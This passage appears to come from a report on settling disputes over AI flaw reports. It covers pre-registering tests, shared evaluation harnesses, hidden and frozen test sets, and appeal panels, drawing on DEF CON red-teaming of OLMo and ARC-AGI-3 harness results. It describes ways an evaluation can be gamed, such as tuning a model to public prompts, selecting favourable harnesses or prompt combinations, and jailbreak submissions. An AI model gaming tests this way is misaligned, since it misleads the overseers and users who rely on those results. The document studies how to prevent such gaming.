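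Either figure could have been the headline result. Gringras had registered a rule excluding blank answers, so a critic can't easily say that he dropped them to get the second figure. The critic can still say that the rule hides a failure, because a doctor who gets a blank answer has received no help. In the main run, GPT-5.2 returned blanks for 73 of 220 doctors' prompts in the paired cases. OpenAI could reply that 85 of the 86 blanks in the whole run had used up the limit on answer length that Gringras set, so a higher limit might have produced an answer.

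Gringras also departed from the plan and disclosed it. The registration ruled out using pilot data in the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. All six models left out a significant amount of information in the published analysis, but only five did under the registered one. Two of the eight predictions failed outright, including the prediction that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. Without a registration, a less candid researcher could have left that prediction out.

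### What the developer registers in return

The developer would deposit its intended-use statement in full, the failure rate it claims, and the result it would accept as a violation. For the dosage chatbot, this could take three sentences:

> At default settings, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to no more than 0.2% of the public's questions about doses of common medicines. We would accept 16 or more dangerous answers to 5,000 questions from the agreed pool as evidence that this claim is false.

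The developer could still add "not for questions about medicines" to the model card later, but everyone would know which wording applied when the tester filed the report. It also couldn't call the questions unrealistic after accepting their source. In the Rekognition dispute, a registration would have held Amazon to a single confidence threshold for police. In the Thomson Reuters dispute, it would have helped the auditors instead, because the Stanford researchers could have seen in advance that they were about to test a tool for the wrong purpose.

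A cautious developer might claim 2% instead of 0.2% to be sure of passing. That is allowed, but its customers would then see the 2%.

Some developers would refuse to register anything, and a tester can't force them. But they would give up a benefit, because a tester who has registered a threshold of 16 dangerous answers and finds nine has to either report a result that favours the developer or explain why the test wasn't reported.

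Both parties could use Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI tests. It lets them change their plans if they document the changes. Carro and colleagues complain that the latest system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the developers chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others and left them out.

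### Why a date proves little

When a drug company registers a trial, the patients haven't taken the drug yet, so nobody can know the results. But a tester could put all 5,000 questions to a publicly released chatbot on Monday, file a plan on Tuesday and "run the test" on Wednesday. If the chatbot's answers vary little from one try to the next, the tester already knows the outcome. A developer could do the same with its own test and register a threshold it knows the model will pass.

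Registration dates in recent AI papers vary in how informative they are. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) has an OSF registration dated May 9, 2026, in which the researchers disclose that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, states that it was registered before the preprint, but this doesn't establish whether the researchers had already seen the data. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discloses a worse case, in which the registration for one analysis was dated a day after someone had computed the result, although the document claimed the opposite. The researchers have withdrawn that document. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models comply with written policies, calls its own forecasts "stated predictions" because no third party can verify that they stayed unchanged.

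Late registration happens in medicine too. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports that 63 of 312 gastroenterology trials were registered retrospectively. But readers can compare a medical trial's start date with its registration date. They can't do this for private chatbot sessions, because only the developer's logs record a tester's session, and outsiders can't see any record of the developer's own.

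Vaccaro's remedy is to make testers disclose how many wordings they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest tester can lie about this, but making a false statement on record is riskier for the tester than saying nothing.

In a two-sided registration, the date is more useful on the developer's side. It shows what the developer was promising on that day. It can't rule out earlier secret testing of the model, but such testing wouldn't change what the developer promised.

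Registering the prompts could also let a developer read them before the test and correct those particular answers. Testers can avoid this with an embargo and a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a registration of this kind from November 3, 2026, which fixed the prompts, scoring and denominators and was embargoed until July 2027 unless the researchers published sooner. A tester in a dispute could publish the hash immediately and the prompts after the test, and the developer could then check that the prompts match the hash.

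### Committing before the model exists

Thomas and colleagues propose confirming a result on the next suitable model, which avoids the problem of secret trials. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify.

Thomas and colleagues tried their 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 false results (73.9%) did not carry over to the next model. In the food task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not, though luck may explain much of that figure. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 54% to 88% for peer review and 58% to 84% for food. Even if a researcher deliberately registered the combination that had misled the current model most, or had misled past models most often, at least 60% of the false results failed to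 carry over.

The researchers then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Seven pairings of a task and a combination had earlier produced a false result on GPT 5.4, and six of those did not produce one on Grok.

Grok 4.20 was still easy to manipulate. Five of its 22 pairings produced a false result, and only one of those five had also worked on GPT 5.4. Someone who had waited for the new model without registering a test could therefore have chosen any of the five. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one combination, although three of these four did so only on the food task. Using newer models therefore offered little protection by itself. Registration helped because it prevented the researchers from searching for a combination that gave a false result.

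A dishonest researcher could register dozens of plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. These safeguards make cheating harder, but a researcher could presumably vary the plans enough to get past AsPredicted's check and hope that nobody looks for the other plans.

The median wait for a new model in the study was only about ten days. The method still doesn't suit a complaint about a chatbot already in use, but it would suit a developer's promise that the next version will fix the flaw. The tester could register the questions under seal, the developer could register the rate it expects, and the tester could run the test on release day. The seal is essential because the developer's staff can use the model before its release.

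The method could also settle an argument over which model should act as judge. The two sides could store the current chatbot's answers and agree to have the next suitable model to be released grade them. Neither side could have tried out that judge beforehand, unless one of them was building it.

### Drawing the prompts after registration

Another way to defeat secret trials is for a third party to choose the prompts at random once both sides have filed their plans. Suppose the agreed pool has 100,000 dosage questions, of which 200 always get a dangerous answer and the rest never do. A test of 5,000 questions could then give very different results:

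| Who chooses the 5,000 questions | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tester who has secretly tried the whole pool | 200 | 4% |
| A developer who has secretly tried the whole pool | 0 | 0% |
| A third party, at random | about 10 | about 0.2% |

If the questions are selected at random, nobody can use secret knowledge to choose them. The random numbers could come from a public lottery held after the plan is filed, so that the third party can't favour anyone.

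The developer could still cheat by finding the 200 bad answers and correcting them before the draw. Those answers would be better, but the test would no longer measure how the product handles questions outside the pool. So the third party should keep the pool secret. Kaur similarly proposes that independent bodies maintain sets of prompts under controlled access.

An even better test would use questions that don't exist when the parties file, such as those users ask the chatbot the following week. Neither side could have tried them, which restores the advantage a drug trial has. But only the developer holds those questions, so the third party would need access to the logs and a way to protect users' privacy. Alternatively, the third party could pay 5,000 people to write one question each, though their questions would be somewhat less realistic.

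*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol along these lines for testing AI systems that do research. The plan is registered first, and an evaluator keeps the private reference data and final scores sealed until the registered rule has selected the result to be judged. Starting an audit also uses up part of a fixed allowance for false alarms, even if nobody finishes it. For the dosage chatbot, a 5% allowance might cover five tests at 1% each, so a tester who abandoned a disappointing first run would have four left. The same kind of limit would stop a developer from restarting a test until the model passed.

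A tester who draws questions at random still has to choose which pool to draw from. A draw of 5,000 questions from ordinary users would include only about 50 leading ones and produce about five dangerous answers to them, too few to learn much about that kind of question. A tester whose complaint is about leading questions should register a pool of them, and the developer should say beforehand whether it accepts that pool as a fair test of its claim.

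### When experiments cost a dollar

Vaccaro writes about experiments with AI agents as participants, but the objections to registering such experiments apply equally to a dispute over a flaw. John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes sense when experiments are expensive, because researchers can't afford to repeat them until they get the result they want. They saw little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment".

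Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since nothing else discourages a researcher from searching for a favourable result. To show how much room there is to search, Vaccaro simulated an experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented their agreement as a sign that the result was robust.

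Horton and colleagues' point about cheap tests matters in disputes, because a developer who doubts a tester's figure can spend a few dollars putting new questions to the chatbot instead of arguing about the tester's motives. But the developer can also be selective, for example by repeating the test twenty times and publishing only the most flattering result. Repeating a cheap test helps most when the person repeating it has committed to a plan beforehand, which takes time but adds little expense.

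Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the experiment, which is useful but doesn't replace registering the test in advance. A rerun shows only that the final version gives the published answer. The code leaves out the prompts and settings that the researcher tried and abandoned, so a carefully selected result would reproduce as well as an honest one.

Critics also point out, correctly, that any single registered set-up is arbitrary. Vaccaro proposes registering several and reporting them all. In the ChatGPT Health dispute, for example, OpenAI and the testers could each have nominated a format for the questions and answers, and the report would have had to include both results.

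A tester can register a plan to estimate a rate and its confidence interval, with no p-value. Registration therefore doesn't require yes-or-no significance tests, though some researchers worry that it favours them.

The last worry is that compulsory registration would discourage accidental discoveries, which are how outsiders find many flaws. Vaccaro would let people explore as much as they like and label the results as exploratory. That seems sufficient, especially since a tester who claims only that a failure can happen doesn't need to register the test.

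### What happened in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

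Registration may not have caused the fall. Every late trial was registered and no early one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. For example, ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause.

Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the registered main one. If the researchers had been free to make those their main outcomes, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have announced a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their registered main outcome. That is close to the 57% that succeeded before 2000.

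Comparisons that don't rely on the year 2000 give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found almost no difference among acupuncture trials, with a significant main result in 55.9% of unregistered trials and 52.7% of registered ones. Researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways, so even the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration.

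A registration also does little if nobody reads it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry, and found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without saying that these weren't in the plan. *COMPare* counted a change as correct if the report declared it.

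The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials breached. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. In an AI dispute, the opposing side has a strong motive to do this checking, but also a motive to treat every small departure from the plan as a scandal.

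### How many AI tests have a registration

AI research has few registrations to check. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that AI research venues don't require them, and that pre-registration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, attracted few submissions in 2020 and 2021. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a standard format for reporting AI tests that includes a pre-registration field. According to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, that field was filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. Its writer has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and an empty field may sometimes mean only that nobody recorded a registration.

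IatroBench is unusual in being a registered test of models the public was already using. But the registration was one-sided, because Gringras registered what would count as withholding information from patients, while the six developers had registered nothing that the results could contradict.

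## What does a shared test harness settle?

A tester and a developer who register the same plan can get different failure rates if they run it on different software. A *harness* is the software that sends prompts to a model, controls its settings, records the answers and scores them. A plan seldom specifies everything a harness does, such as how long it waits for an answer before timing out. If both sides use the same harness and can read its code, neither has to guess these details, although they may still disagree about which questions to ask and which answers are dangerous.

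### From prompt file to score

Suppose someone puts 1,000 leading questions to the dosage chatbot. The harness turns the file of questions into a failure rate in eight steps, and someone has to make a choice at each step.

| Step | Choice | How it can change the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt file | Which questions to include | Dropping the hardest questions lowers it |
| Wrap each question | System prompt, extra instructions | "Answer in one word" leaves no room for a warning |
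| Send it | Model version, temperature, effort, tools, length limit | A web search may correct a wrong dose |
| Handle errors | Number of retries, treatment of blanks | Counting a blank as safe lowers it, and counting it as a failure raises it |
| Continue the conversation | How much of it the model can still see | A model that has lost the patient's age may give the wrong dose |
| Store the answer | Whole answer or an extract | An extract may lack the warning, or the dangerous part |
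| Score it | Judge and instructions | A strict judge raises it |
| Add up the scores | Denominator | Adding ordinary questions lowers it |

Even a choice as dull as the length limit can change the measured failure rate. Say the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers to the 1,000 questions, and the harness cuts off every answer after 100 words. If the cut removes a crucial warning from 60 of the safe answers, the judge will count 160 dangerous answers, and the failure rate will be 16% instead of 10%. If it instead removes the dangerous advice from 40 of the bad answers, the judge will count only 60, and the rate will be 6%. The limit may be a default that a programmer picked to save money, so neither party necessarily intended either result.

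### The log and the filter at DEF CON

The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise built their harness from four existing pieces of software. They formatted the results with Inspect, a language-model testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Inspect stores a test's inputs, results and settings in a standard form, so the panel could read every report in the same way.

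The combined system logged every prompt and every answer. McGregor and colleagues write that this stopped participants from making misleading claims by selecting only the failures. When the panel spot-checked the logs, it found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. But anyone can download OLMo, so a participant could have rehearsed on a private copy, where the system logged nothing, and then submitted only the prompts that worked.

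Participants who shared a harness also shared its mistakes. OLMo's safety filter was set more permissively than expected, which made the system easier to jailbreak for all 495 participants. If they had repeated one another's tests, they would have agreed closely on a failure rate higher than the stricter setting would have produced. Agreement between people who use the same harness shows that the test is repeatable, but they could all be repeating the same error.

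### How GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 70.3% and 100%

The clearest recent measurements of how much a harness matters come from a test of ability rather than harm. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that builds AI benchmarks. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, and 100% means it finished every level in no more actions than that median. The game registers whether a level is complete, so nobody needs to judge it. This removes one of the worst sources of disagreement, but the two sides still disagreed about a lot.

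In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI wrote its own version, which kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With this version, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

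OpenAI could diagnose the problem partly because ARC Prize publishes so much. The foundation had earlier reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two older models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and released its analysis tools. OpenAI credits that work with prompting it to examine its own model's attempts. With only the score, OpenAI could have said little more than that 7.8% seemed low.

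François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that he accepted general settings that a developer offers to all users of its API, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that allowing such settings could create "a potential parity issue" between developers, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

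By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. The *standard harness* gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's own features for managing memory, including private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores from both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

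| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

ARC Prize's *Results* prints one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model. The 97.72% for Fable 5.2 can't be the standard-harness score that Faisal gives, so it probably came from the adapter. If it did, switching harnesses reverses the ranking, with Anthropic's model leading OpenAI's by 11 points on the standard harness and trailing it by two on the adapter.

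Extra spending doesn't explain the adapter's advantage. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running GPT-6 Astra cost less with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the model scored 98.6% for about $17,300 with the adapter and 62.7% for about $26,100 without it. Scores also varied much less across effort levels with the adapter, from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness. A rival could therefore have made the model look much worse by choosing which standard-harness score to report.

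### Which score is fair for which claim

The 100% figure is the right one for judging what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with the tools its developer supplies. A company building a product on OpenAI's interface can switch on the same features, and OpenAI says it uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The 70.3% and 81.2% figures are better for comparing models under identical conditions. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness on the grounds that a truly general AI ought to manage with it.

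Identical conditions can still favour one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so a harness that deletes that reasoning may lower their scores more than those of a model that writes everything into its visible notes. I don't think this makes the standard score wrong, but calling a harness "standard" doesn't show that it is neutral.

A claim about progress over time must compare scores from the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which was true with the adapter. The *Results* table lists that model's 99.95% with the adapter in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* called "an enormous jump".

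The Decoder's headline comparison from July had a similar problem. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%, which came from OpenAI's own harness on the public games, with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which came from ARC Prize's harness on the hidden ones. OpenAI's model may have been better, but a fair comparison would have tested both models on the same games, each with its developer's memory features.

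Even the human benchmark has two values. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%. These are compatible, because the first figure measures whether people can finish a game and the second measures how efficiently a typical tester played. GPT-5.6's score of 38.3% is therefore either well under half of the human level or about four fifths of it, depending on which figure is used.

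The same choices arise in a dispute over harm. If a harness wipes the dosage chatbot's memory between messages, the chatbot may recommend two more tablets to a user who has already reported taking eight. The developer could rightly object that the real product would have kept the earlier message. But if the real chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, the same harness would miss those failures and produce a failure rate that is too low. A tester estimating what the public experiences should use the product's own memory system. If that system works like the provider adapter, though, the tester can't read everything the model carried forward, which makes a failure harder to explain.

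### Shopping for a harness

A party that can choose its harness after seeing the scores has a new way to get the result it wants. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got very different scores on the same public games under three harnesses.

| Harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that leaves the model unchanged but makes it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Under Chollet's rule, Schema would be ineligible for an official score because its makers designed it for this kind of game.

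Zeng and colleagues also reran Schema with more reasoning effort on every game where it first scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. This adds some luck to the overall score, as publishing the best of several model versions does, but luck can't explain most of a rise from 13% to 95%. Nobody could use this rule on a real task, because it requires knowing the score before deciding which attempt to keep.

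A custom harness is fair evidence for some claims in a dispute over a flaw. If a tester builds elaborate software that gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot, the result shows what a determined attacker could do, but not what ordinary customers experience. Developers are tempted to do the opposite and test for dangerous abilities with a bare harness, then report that the model has none. On the evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, a low score from a bare harness is weak support for claiming that a model lacks an ability.

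Both sides can limit this by naming the harness and its version when they register the test. If they can't agree on one harness, they can publish labeled results from two, as ARC Prize did. The labels only help if people quote them with the scores, and "100%" is much easier to repeat than "100% with a provider adapter".

### Hidden prompts

Keeping some prompts secret is the usual defence against a developer training its model on those in a shared harness. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only on hidden puzzles, to reduce the risk that a system has seen the answers or become tuned to the test. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also uses public prompts for practice and hidden ones for official tests.

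Comparing a chatbot's results on public and hidden questions can reveal whether it was tuned to the public ones. Suppose a tester writes 2,000 dosage questions, publishes a random half and hides the rest. The chatbot at first fails on 10% of each half. If the developer then trains it on the public half, it might fail on 1% of those and still on 10% of the hidden ones. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than three points, so the nine-point gap is strong evidence that the improvement doesn't extend to new questions.

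Comparing public and hidden scores can reveal tuning only if the two sets of questions are equally hard. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the winner of a 2020 competition scored 39% on public puzzles from the first ARC benchmark and 17% on hidden ones. The drop could reflect tuning, but ARC Prize now says that the public puzzles were easier, and GPT-4o, a general model included as a baseline, also fell from 9% to 5%. A third system scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

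Test puzzles are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the prompts there. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the prompts, but admits that some may leak anyway, so it calls these puzzles "semi-private". It also turns off web search during tests, releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, and watches for a narrowing gap between public and hidden scores, which could indicate a leak. That last check works when the public puzzles are easier. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expects the hidden games to be easier, so a leak would widen the gap.

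When test prompts are hidden, no one else can check whether they are any good. Chouldechova and colleagues could object to the request for dating-app tips in a "harmful" test because they could read the prompt. If it had been secret, the developer would have had to accept a failure it could reasonably dispute. One remedy is to have a reviewer acceptable to both sides read the hidden prompts before the test, and to publish them once a newer set replaces them.

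### Frozen versions

A shared harness can't make a test repeatable if the model changes between runs. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they have, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. The tester then has a record of failures that no longer happen, and the developer can accurately say that it couldn't reproduce them.

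The developer could prevent this by keeping a *frozen version*, a copy of the model, system prompt and filters as they were when the report arrived, and giving the tester access to it until the dispute ends. This costs money, and the copy may need to stay off the public site if the flaw is dangerous. With a downloadable model like OLMo, the tester can save a copy.

Without a frozen version, a tester can still check for large changes by asking the same 500 leading questions at the start and end of the test. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 5% in between, the difference would be statistically significant about 85% of the time. A fall from 10% to 8% would be significant only about 20% of the time.

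Both sides also need to freeze their published figures. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. The listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. These changes may have been corrections of honest mistakes, but a reader who quoted a figure before it changed would be citing a number OpenAI had since replaced. A dated list of changes at the foot of the page would have solved this problem.

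The harness's own rules can drift too. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run on the semi-private games at $10,000, yet ARC Prize lists more than $17,000 for every one of GPT-6 Astra's results. Under the policy, ARC Prize also uses a single run instead of averaging several, which keeps costs down but means that a one- or two-point lead near the top of the table may be luck.

### Re-checking accepted reports automatically

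Cattell and colleagues propose automating the verification of flaw reports. ARC Prize's procedure for outside entries suggests what this could involve. An entrant submits a program that runs without manual help. Staff read the code, replace the public puzzles with hidden ones and start the program, which has 12 hours to finish. They accept a new score only if the public and hidden results roughly agree, which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 percentage points. That margin is too wide for the check to be very informative about a system that scores 8%.

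To report a flaw, the tester would submit the prompts, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of failures that counts as a violation. The harness could run the test once to verify the report, and again whenever the developer released a new version. If the failures returned, the report would reopen even if the tester hadn't noticed them.

The developer could pass every re-check by correcting only the answers to the stored questions, so each run should include new questions of the same kind. Repeated re-checks also create a multiple-comparisons problem. If 100 fixed flaws are re-checked at each monthly release, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the harness would wrongly reopen about 60 reports a year. Automatically running a second test on fresh questions before reopening a report would reduce that to about three.

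## Who should decide, and by what rules?

A harness can re-check a flaw report only after someone, usually the developer, has accepted it. Cattell and colleagues argue that the developer shouldn't have sole authority to accept or reject reports, especially when nobody else can verify that the flaw exists. Under their proposal, *coordinated flaw disclosure*, the developer rules first, and the tester can then appeal to an *adjudicator*, a person or panel ideally independent of both sides.

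### From report to ruling

Suppose the dosage chatbot's model card promises dangerous answers to no more than 0.2% of dosage questions. A tester asks 1,000 leading questions, gets 100 dangerous answers and reports a flaw. Cattell and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. The tester submits the prompts, the answers the model should not have given, and an argument that these violate the model card. A single example is enough to file.
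2. The developer, or someone it authorises, checks that the examples show what the report says they show. If they don't, the developer rejects the report on technical grounds.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the model's scope and contrary to its intent. If it isn't, the developer rejects the report on scope grounds. If the data support the report but are incomplete or flawed, the developer can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
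4. The tester can appeal to the panel against any rejection.

| Ground | What the developer might say | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Those answers aren't dangerous" | Pharmacists who read the answers |
| Scope | "The chatbot isn't for medical questions" | The model card in force at the time |
| Statistical | "Leading questions are rare" | The developer's traffic records |

The statistical objection would succeed here because leading questions make up only 1% of the chatbot's dosage traffic, and the failure rate over all dosage questions is just under 0.2%. But the tester can't check these figures, so the panel may ask the developer for the data behind its rejection. If the data don't refute the report, the panel can accept it, and the developer must start on a remedy.

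The panel and the developer decide together whether the data are too sensitive for the tester to see. This protects users' privacy and trade secrets, but the tester could lose because of evidence that only the other side has read. It would be fairer to let the tester nominate an expert to review the data under a confidentiality agreement. It would also be fairer for the panel to draw its own random sample from the logs, because otherwise the developer could choose which records to show.

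The four steps also have no deadlines, so a developer could stall by never ruling. Security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish. A panel could likewise treat 90 days without a ruling as a rejection, which the tester could then appeal.

Some appeals would depend more on judgement than on data. Cattell and colleagues mention models that satisfy one stated intent by violating another. If a moderation system is meant both to be politically balanced and to enforce its rules equally, and one party's supporters break the rules far more often, it can't do both. For common uses that the model card leaves out, the panel could recommend changing the card or adding temporary safeguards. It could also decide that the public should know about an out-of-scope harm.

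### Appeals in software security

Cattell and colleagues took the idea of an appeal from software security. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system gives publicly known vulnerabilities shared reference numbers. According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, nearly 500 organisations can issue these numbers. Many are software vendors, which rule on reports about their own products.

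The CVE Program (2022) requires anyone disputing a vulnerability record to start with the numbering authority responsible for it. A party that rejects the outcome can appeal to the authority's supervising body, called a Root, then to a Top-Level Root and finally to a Council of Roots. If a supplier refuses to request a number or can't be reached, MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the system, will consider a request directly from whoever found the vulnerability.

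Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case in which a vendor's refusal was not final. The vendor, which had numbering authority, disagreed with a researcher's report, and a second numbering authority took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two authorities in touch, and after further discussion the second authority published the record itself.

VulDB, another numbering authority, marks an entry as disputed if it finds an objection reasonable, and publishes the objector's reasons beside the entry. It revokes an entry only if the entry is entirely wrong. This approach would suit AI flaws because readers could see a tester's figure of 10% and a developer's figure of 0.2% together, with the reason they differ.

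Cattell and colleagues also cite an appeals process at Bugcrowd and a mediation process at HackerOne, two companies that run vulnerability reporting programmes for other businesses. Both companies have a reason to keep those businesses happy, because they are customers. A mediator also normally helps two sides agree and can't impose a ruling.

| System | Who rules first | Where a rejected report can go | Main standard |
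|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Numbering authority, often the vendor | Root, Top-Level Root, Council of Roots | One definition of a vulnerability |
| Bugcrowd and HackerOne | Usually the business or the platform | The platform's appeal or mediation | The business's list of what is in scope |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Developer | Independent panel | The model card, with statistical evidence |

An AI panel would have the harder job because it would have to interpret a different model card in each dispute and then decide whether a set of prompts was representative.

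### Two days at DEF CON

The main evidence on how such a procedure works in practice comes from the exercise at DEF CON in August 2024, where 495 participants filed 200 reports about OLMo. McGregor and colleagues write that the panel paid $7,400 of its $10,000 prize fund.

The panel judged whether each reported flaw was significant, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the documentation. Each report was a small scientific argument that needed its own peer review, so the panel made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. It sent most reports back after the quick checks because the flaws weren't significant enough.

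A returned report could still succeed. Panel members explained in person what was missing, and volunteers acting as ombudspeople helped participants revise. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this support, so the same procedure may not work through an online form.

The panel offered $500 for patterns of failure and added a $50 award for single failures to avoid discouraging people who were still learning to collect systematic evidence. After a day, it stopped paying the $50 award for jailbreaks because participants were submitting too many of them.

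McGregor and colleagues believe that the security engineer who earned $2,350 would have given up without the early $50 awards. They also believe the engineer would not have later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus without the stricter rule. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on one person's experience.

The engineer received nearly a third of all the money paid. Subtracting the $1,000 bonus and the engineer's $350 in small awards leaves $6,050, enough for at most 12 awards of $500. So no more than 6% of the 200 reports earned a $500 award, even with experts available to help.

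The judges came from the Allen Institute, which made OLMo, and the UL Research Institutes, which worked with it on safety. They also changed the rules halfway through. In a dispute with money or reputation at stake, this would be a serious problem, because a developer could raise the standard whenever too many reports began to succeed.

It probably did little harm at DEF CON. One of the changes favoured the participants, and the panel announced the other before the second day instead of using it to take back awards. The Allen Institute had also invited people to refute deliberately overstated claims about a free model, so it had less to lose than a company defending its main product. But nobody independent reviewed the panel's decisions, so we don't know how often it wrongly rejected a report.

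Before the event, Cattell and colleagues wrote that a panel of independent experts would mediate disputes there. Longpre and colleagues later described the panel as independent, but McGregor and colleagues, who ran it, call it a "vendor panel" and report no ruling by an independent body. The exercise therefore tested submission, triage and review by the developer's side, but not the appeal, which is meant to protect testers from the developer.

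A future panel could change its rules fairly by applying changes only to reports filed after the announcement. It could also publish its decisions. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public list of successful and perhaps unsuccessful reports, mainly so that newcomers can see what a good one looks like. The list would also help outsiders notice if the panel treated similar reports differently.

### How much proof should a report need?

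The panel's $50 and $500 awards raise the question of how strict a panel should be when more money is at stake. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study this problem for a case in which a drug company knows whether its drug works but the regulator doesn't.

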